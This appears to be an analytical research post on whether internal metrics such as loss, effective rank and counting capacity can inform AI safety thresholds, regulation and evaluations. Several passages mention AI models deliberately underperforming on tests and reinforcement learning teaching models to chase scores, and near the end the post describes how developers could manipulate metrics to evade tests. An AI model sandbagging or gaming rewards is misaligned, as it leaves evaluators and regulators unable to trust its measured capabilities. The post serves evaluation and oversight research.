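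*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) handles a similar problem better. Dai and Fan show a model a row of identical symbols and ask how many there are. The model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. This is a behavioural score, because it comes from marking the model's answers. They also study the activations of six models, but the correlations below use only the behavioural score.

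The study compared counting capacity with 66 public benchmarks. One of these, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, was the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. To control for general capability, the study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Benchmark | Correlation with counting capacity | Partial correlation, given the index |
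|---|---|---|
| Balrog | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| WeirdML | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| METR time horizon | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Balrog had the highest raw correlation, but it fell to almost zero after the adjustment. The partial correlation for the METR horizon is based on 24 models and has a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.87. Its p-value is about 0.00005 and stays below 0.004 after correction for all 66 benchmarks, including those with too few shared models to test.

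Dai and Fan also report the weaknesses. Eleven of the 24 models come from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, and without the Anthropic models the partial correlation is 0.65. When they held out one developer at a time, adding counting capacity raised R² for the METR horizon from 0.81 to 0.90, but the interval for the gain runs from −0.24 to 0.30, so counting capacity may not improve prediction for a new developer. The interval of 0.39 to 0.87 is probably also too narrow, because it comes from resampling models individually even though several are successive versions of the same model.

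The index is a demanding control, but it does not measure model size. Counting capacity correlates with parameter count at 0.69 across 103 models, and most developers in the METR comparison do not publish their models' parameter counts, so size could still explain part of the 0.74.

The researchers then ran a follow-up, with the models, predictions and analysis fixed in advance, to test whether counting capacity also tracks how many object swaps a model can follow. With the models' reasoning mode off, the correlation was 0.66 across 22 models. It fell to 0.31 without the Anthropic models, and to 0.24 when the researchers compared models only with others from the same developer. They conclude that the relation mainly reflects differences between developers. Publishing a planned test that weakens the original idea gives readers more reason to trust the rest of the paper.

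### What to fix in advance

A study of an internal metric can follow the same approach by publishing a short plan before anyone compares the metric with the scores. The plan should settle:

- **The metric.** Give the exact formula, the normalisation, the input text and the expected direction. If there are several candidates, list all of them and the correction for trying them.
- **The layer.** Name one relative depth for every model, or include the search over layers in the shuffle test.
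- **The models.** State a rule for including them and group them into families. Exclude a model only for a reason that someone could check without seeing its score, such as a corrupted file. Calculate the power from the effective number of models.
- **The controls.** List the scale variables, the shape of the curve for each, and the capability score. Give the size-only baseline the same freedom as the metric, so if the metric's direction can differ between groups, the direction for size can too.

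Researchers often have to depart from their analysis plan, for example when a model will not load. They can still report the planned analysis alongside the revised one, and save any metric they discovered along the way for a test on new models.

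## Deciding whether a metric may inform a safety decision

A metric that adds a little information beyond scale may be good enough for some safety decisions and far too weak for others, depending mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The table lists four possible uses, starting with the one where errors would do the least harm. Each use requires the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

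| Use | Cost of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hint for researchers | Some wasted research time | A correlation among models of equal size that untrained copies do not reproduce |
| Trigger for further testing | An unnecessary test, or a dangerous model left untested | Better predictions in unseen families than scale, loss and cheap benchmarks give |
| Corroboration when test results are in doubt | Confidence in a wrong result | Known miss and false-alarm rates for the dangerous capability itself, both before and after post-training |
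| Ground for clearing a model | Release of a dangerous model | A very low miss rate across many independent dangerous models, even when developers try to game the metric |

Researchers looking for leads can tolerate a metric that is often wrong. The neural-collapse measures that tracked loss across 21 copies of one small model are a reasonable lead, but nobody should base a release decision on them.

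Using a metric to trigger extra tests is fairly safe as long as it can only add to the tests the developer would run anyway. But the metric has to improve on the predictions the evaluator can already make with little compute. Besides parameter count, the evaluator can measure loss in one pass through some text, or run a small part of a benchmark, which can closely predict the full score. The improvement also has to hold in model families that weren't used to develop the metric, because the model that most needs testing may well come from a new training recipe.

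Predicting general benchmark scores is not enough to show that a metric tracks a dangerous capability. Two models with equal general ability can differ greatly in a dangerous one if only one developer removed the relevant text from the training data. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* adds that benchmark scores can usually rank models but not measure the distance between them, so a small difference in score could accompany a very large difference in real capability. To test the metric directly, researchers would train some copies of a base model on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject and other copies on an equal amount of unrelated text, then check whether the metric tells the two groups apart. They would repeat the check after post-training, since people use the post-trained version.

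Using a metric to clear a model requires far more evidence. To be 95% confident that the metric misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a developer would need to see it flag about 300 independent dangerous models without a miss. Closely related models provide less evidence than independent ones, so no internal metric is likely to meet this standard soon.

### A size rule with and without a metric

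Suppose a regulator must choose which of 1,000 models will get a full set of dangerous-capability tests. Unknown to the regulator, 100 of the models are dangerous. One rule flags every model above a certain size. A combined rule also flags any smaller model whose internal metric exceeds a cut-off. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, of 100 | Harmless models flagged, of 900 | Tests to run |
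|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Size or metric | 84 | 126 | 210 |

The metric finds four more dangerous models and causes 36 more false alarms. If each test costs $200,000, the 40 extra tests cost $8 million, or $2 million for each additional dangerous model found. The extra tests are worth paying for if missing such a model would cause more than $2 million in damage on average, which seems likely for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

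The cost of finding a dangerous model depends heavily on how rare such models are. If 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous and the false-alarm rates stay at 10% and 14%, using the metric causes 396 extra false alarms and finds the same four dangerous models, at a cost of $20 million per model found.

Before adopting the metric, the regulator should compare it with the size-only baseline by estimating how many dangerous models the same 40 tests would find under a lower size threshold. The current threshold leaves 830 models unflagged, of which 20 are dangerous, so testing 40 of them at random would find about one. The metric finds four. But the largest unflagged models are probably more dangerous than the average, and testing the 40 largest might find five. In that case, the regulator should lower the threshold and not use the metric. If the 40 largest include only two dangerous models, the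 metric finds two more with the same number of tests.

A metric that is useful as a trigger for closer testing can still provide little reassurance, as the same figures show. Among the 830 models below the size threshold, 2.4% are dangerous. Of the 40 that the metric flags, 10% are dangerous, which is a good reason to look more closely at them. Of the 790 that it does not flag, 2.0% are dangerous. A clean result therefore lowers the risk only from 2.4% to 2.0%, which is too small a reduction to justify skipping a test.

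Real studies will estimate these rates much less precisely, since few models have confirmed dangerous capabilities. If a metric flags four out of five such models, its observed detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%.

### What safety decisions rest on now

European law already uses scale to classify models. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A model with 70 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim is to capture the most advanced models.

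A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Scale alone is therefore enough to bring a model under scrutiny, but ending that scrutiny requires evidence about what the model can do. This seems reasonable, and the same rule should apply to internal metrics.

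The European Commission can also decide to place a model in this class using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include parameter count, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. None is an internal metric in the sense used here, but Article 51 allows the Commission to supplement the Act's "indicators and benchmarks", so it could add one.

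Developers can estimate training compute before a run ends, when it is still too early to measure any metric of the finished weights. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, developers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, because large training runs take considerable planning. Researchers could measure a metric on early checkpoints instead, but effective rank falls, rises and falls again during training, so an early value may not predict the final one well.

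Developers' policies rely more on tests and judgement. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe in words what a model must be able to do. For chemical and biological weapons, one threshold is met if a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. For automated research, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities as a whole advance at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

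None of these thresholds is a number computed from weights or activations. The policy does call for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but as part of assessing how the model tends to behave, not how capable it is.

OpenAI's public reporting on automated research also uses behavioural measures. *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also tracks how much researchers use the agents.

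Anthropic has had trouble both judging whether a model crosses a capability threshold and predicting future capabilities. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold at the time, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version of its policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic later acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions that far ahead, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. A metric that forecast the next model's dangerous capabilities would have helped in both cases.

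### Why evaluators want more signals

Behavioural tests are reaching their limits, as METR's staff reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

One difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In the suite METR used earlier in the year, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million.

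The human times also add uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon for any one model, but a decision about whether to release a model relies on that model's horizon.

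METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful. People have to mark such work, so scoring is slow and a threshold is hard to set.

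This uncertainty can make it hard to tell whether a safety threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a twofold speedup in progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but the 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold is well inside it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that the benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

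An internal metric cannot by itself settle cases where tests fail, because researchers calibrate internal metrics against benchmark scores. If those scores leave out judgement, the metric's relation to judgement is unknown, and if they stop at 16-hour tasks, any claim about 60-hour tasks is an extrapolation. Validating a metric for such cases requires other evidence about them, such as the later performance of models whose early test results were in doubt.

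Evaluators already have other ways to check a doubtful result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two from its assessment of GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Both increased METR's confidence in its measurements. An internal metric would also have to provide information that these methods don't.

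### A proposed limit based on loss

Loss is an internal metric that is computed from next-token probabilities and needs no marked answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed it as a basis for safety limits. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level, based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

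Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on its internal codebase, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This is a strong record over several generations, but parameter count and training compute also changed greatly over that period, and the published losses do not separate their effects. As Pachocki stresses, the losses also did not predict which capabilities would appear.

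Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

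| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Loss measured before that stage cannot reflect this gain.

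These are only seven models from two developers, but they show that loss can miss very large gains. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would put them closer to a fixed limit, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If the first splits it into 250 tokens and the second into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, only the second model's developer would have to stop. Dividing total loss by bytes instead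 of tokens removes this difference, but not differences in how closely the test text resembles each developer's training data.

OpenAI acknowledges most of these problems, including that loss does not reflect gains from reasoning, and the proposal allows for other measurements. By the standards above, loss is a good candidate for a trigger that adds tests when loss falls sharply, but a flat loss does not justify running fewer tests.

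### Post-training, inference and small calibration sets

Metrics computed from weights probably share this weakness. The weight spectra that identified a model's ancestry barely changed under fine-tuning, which helps in tracing related models but is a concern when measuring capability. If the spectra of o3 and GPT-4o were as similar as those of a Llama model and its fine-tuned versions, no rule based on them could identify the stronger model. It is still unknown whether heavy reinforcement learning leaves a clearer trace in the weights, but researchers could study this using open models with published checkpoints from each training stage.

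A more basic problem is that metrics based only on a model's weights don't account for inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model can solve harder problems when it has time to write out more steps, but its weights stay the same, so the metric is the same whether the model answers at once or works for hours with search tools. An evaluator could instead measure activations during long reasoning, but would then have to specify the task, the tools and the time allowed, which makes the procedure more like an ordinary capability test.

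Another weakness is the limited range of models available for calibration. Researchers can compute weight metrics only on models whose weights they have, and can run controlled comparisons only on models they can afford to train. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 13,000 times larger than the largest of the 108 models in the effective-rank study, and would have had kinds of post-training that those models did not.

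A developer could avoid some of this by calibrating the metric on its own unreleased models, which include large ones with full training records. The result would be more relevant, but outsiders might not be able to check it.

### Standing in for undisclosed compute

The best argument for internal metrics is that outsiders often don't know a model's scale, so even a metric that adds nothing beyond scale can inform them. Even a review with deep access may not make the relevant facts public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

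An auditor may have a model's weights but not its training records. The auditor can count the parameters in seconds, but a model with 70 billion parameters crosses the EU threshold only if it trained on more than about 24 trillion tokens. A metric that closely tracked the number of training tokens would help the auditor judge whether it did, even if the metric had no relation to capability at equal scale. If the developer declared 10 trillion tokens and the auditor estimated 40 trillion from the metric, the auditor would have a reason to ask for the records.

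A metric used to estimate training compute needs a different test, because the auditor wants to use the same relationship with scale that would confound a claim about capability. Researchers can validate the metric on open models with published token counts, which are much easier to find than confirmed dangerous models. They would still have to hold out whole model families and compare the result with a guess based on parameter count alone. Batch size and weight decay affect some metrics as much as the token budget does, so the estimates might be too rough to detect anything except large discrepancies.

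This works only for someone who has the weights. A regulator who can only send questions to a closed model would need a metric based on its next-token probabilities, and developers may not provide those either. The estimate would also miss compute that went into a teacher model and, if the metric barely responds to post-training, much of the compute used there.

Internal metrics could also help when a benchmark is contaminated or a model deliberately underperforms, since a metric that uses no graded answers is less exposed to both problems. Such a metric is useful here if it stays informative when the benchmark fails, even if it is no better than a reliable benchmark. Researchers can check this by training models to underperform on a test deliberately, then checking whether the metric still reflects what those models can do.

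### When developers optimise the metric

A metric can predict capability without affecting it. Hidden-state width alone predicted the OPT models' HellaSwag scores well, because developers who build wider models usually also give them more parameters and more computation. Width will keep predicting scores as long as developers keep doing this.

A rule based on a metric can change how developers build models. If regulators tested every model above a certain width, a developer could build a narrower model with more layers and get similar capability without the test. If a large width earned some reward, a developer could pad the hidden states with coordinates that the model never uses. Either way, the developer would change the metric directly, and its correlation with capability, which came from the old way of building models, would no longer hold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which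 says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Kaplan raises the same concern about loss.

Some metrics are easy to change without changing the model's outputs. Many models multiply each coordinate of the final hidden state by a learned gain just before the unembedding matrix. A developer can multiply one of these gains by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of the matrix by the same number, and every output will stay the same. Suppose the matrix is diagonal with entries 4, 2, 1 and 1, and every gain is 1. Moving those four values into the gains makes the matrix's singular values all equal, which raises its effective rank from 3.36 to 4.

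A developer can manipulate loss in a similar way, by halving all of a model's token scores before the test and doubling them again before release. Halving the scores makes the model's predictions less confident. If the right token had a probability of 0.9 and one alternative had 0.1, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.29.

An auditor can undo both tricks by multiplying the gains back into the matrix and rescaling the token scores to minimize the loss. Changes made during training are harder to undo. Larger batches raised effective rank in the small models trained on the Pile, and an extra training term can push a model's representations apart with little effect on its perplexity. A developer who knew the cut-off could use such settings to keep a model on the favorable side of it. Even a company with no intention to deceive will drift toward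 such settings if it tries many training recipes and keeps those that avoid costly tests.

A metric that actually affects capability is harder to game, since moving it to the safe side should make the model weaker. Experiments that change only the metric are therefore essential before it becomes a binding limit, though optional if it only guides research. These experiments are not sufficient, because capability can also rise while the metric barely changes. Lower loss in next-word prediction probably makes models more capable, but o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warns, and flawed rewards at that stage can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

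Compute thresholds face the same pressure, and better training methods weaken them even when nobody is trying to avoid them. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold ten times the EU's would have missed them. But a developer who cuts training compute has to find another source of capability, which isn't necessary when moving a gain from one matrix to another.

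A developer's incentive to game a metric depends on how the metric is used. The incentive is small if the metric only guides research, larger if it can trigger expensive tests, and largest if a good value can clear a model for release. Regulators can weaken this incentive by testing some unflagged models at random, which would also show whether the miss rate has risen since they adopted the rule.
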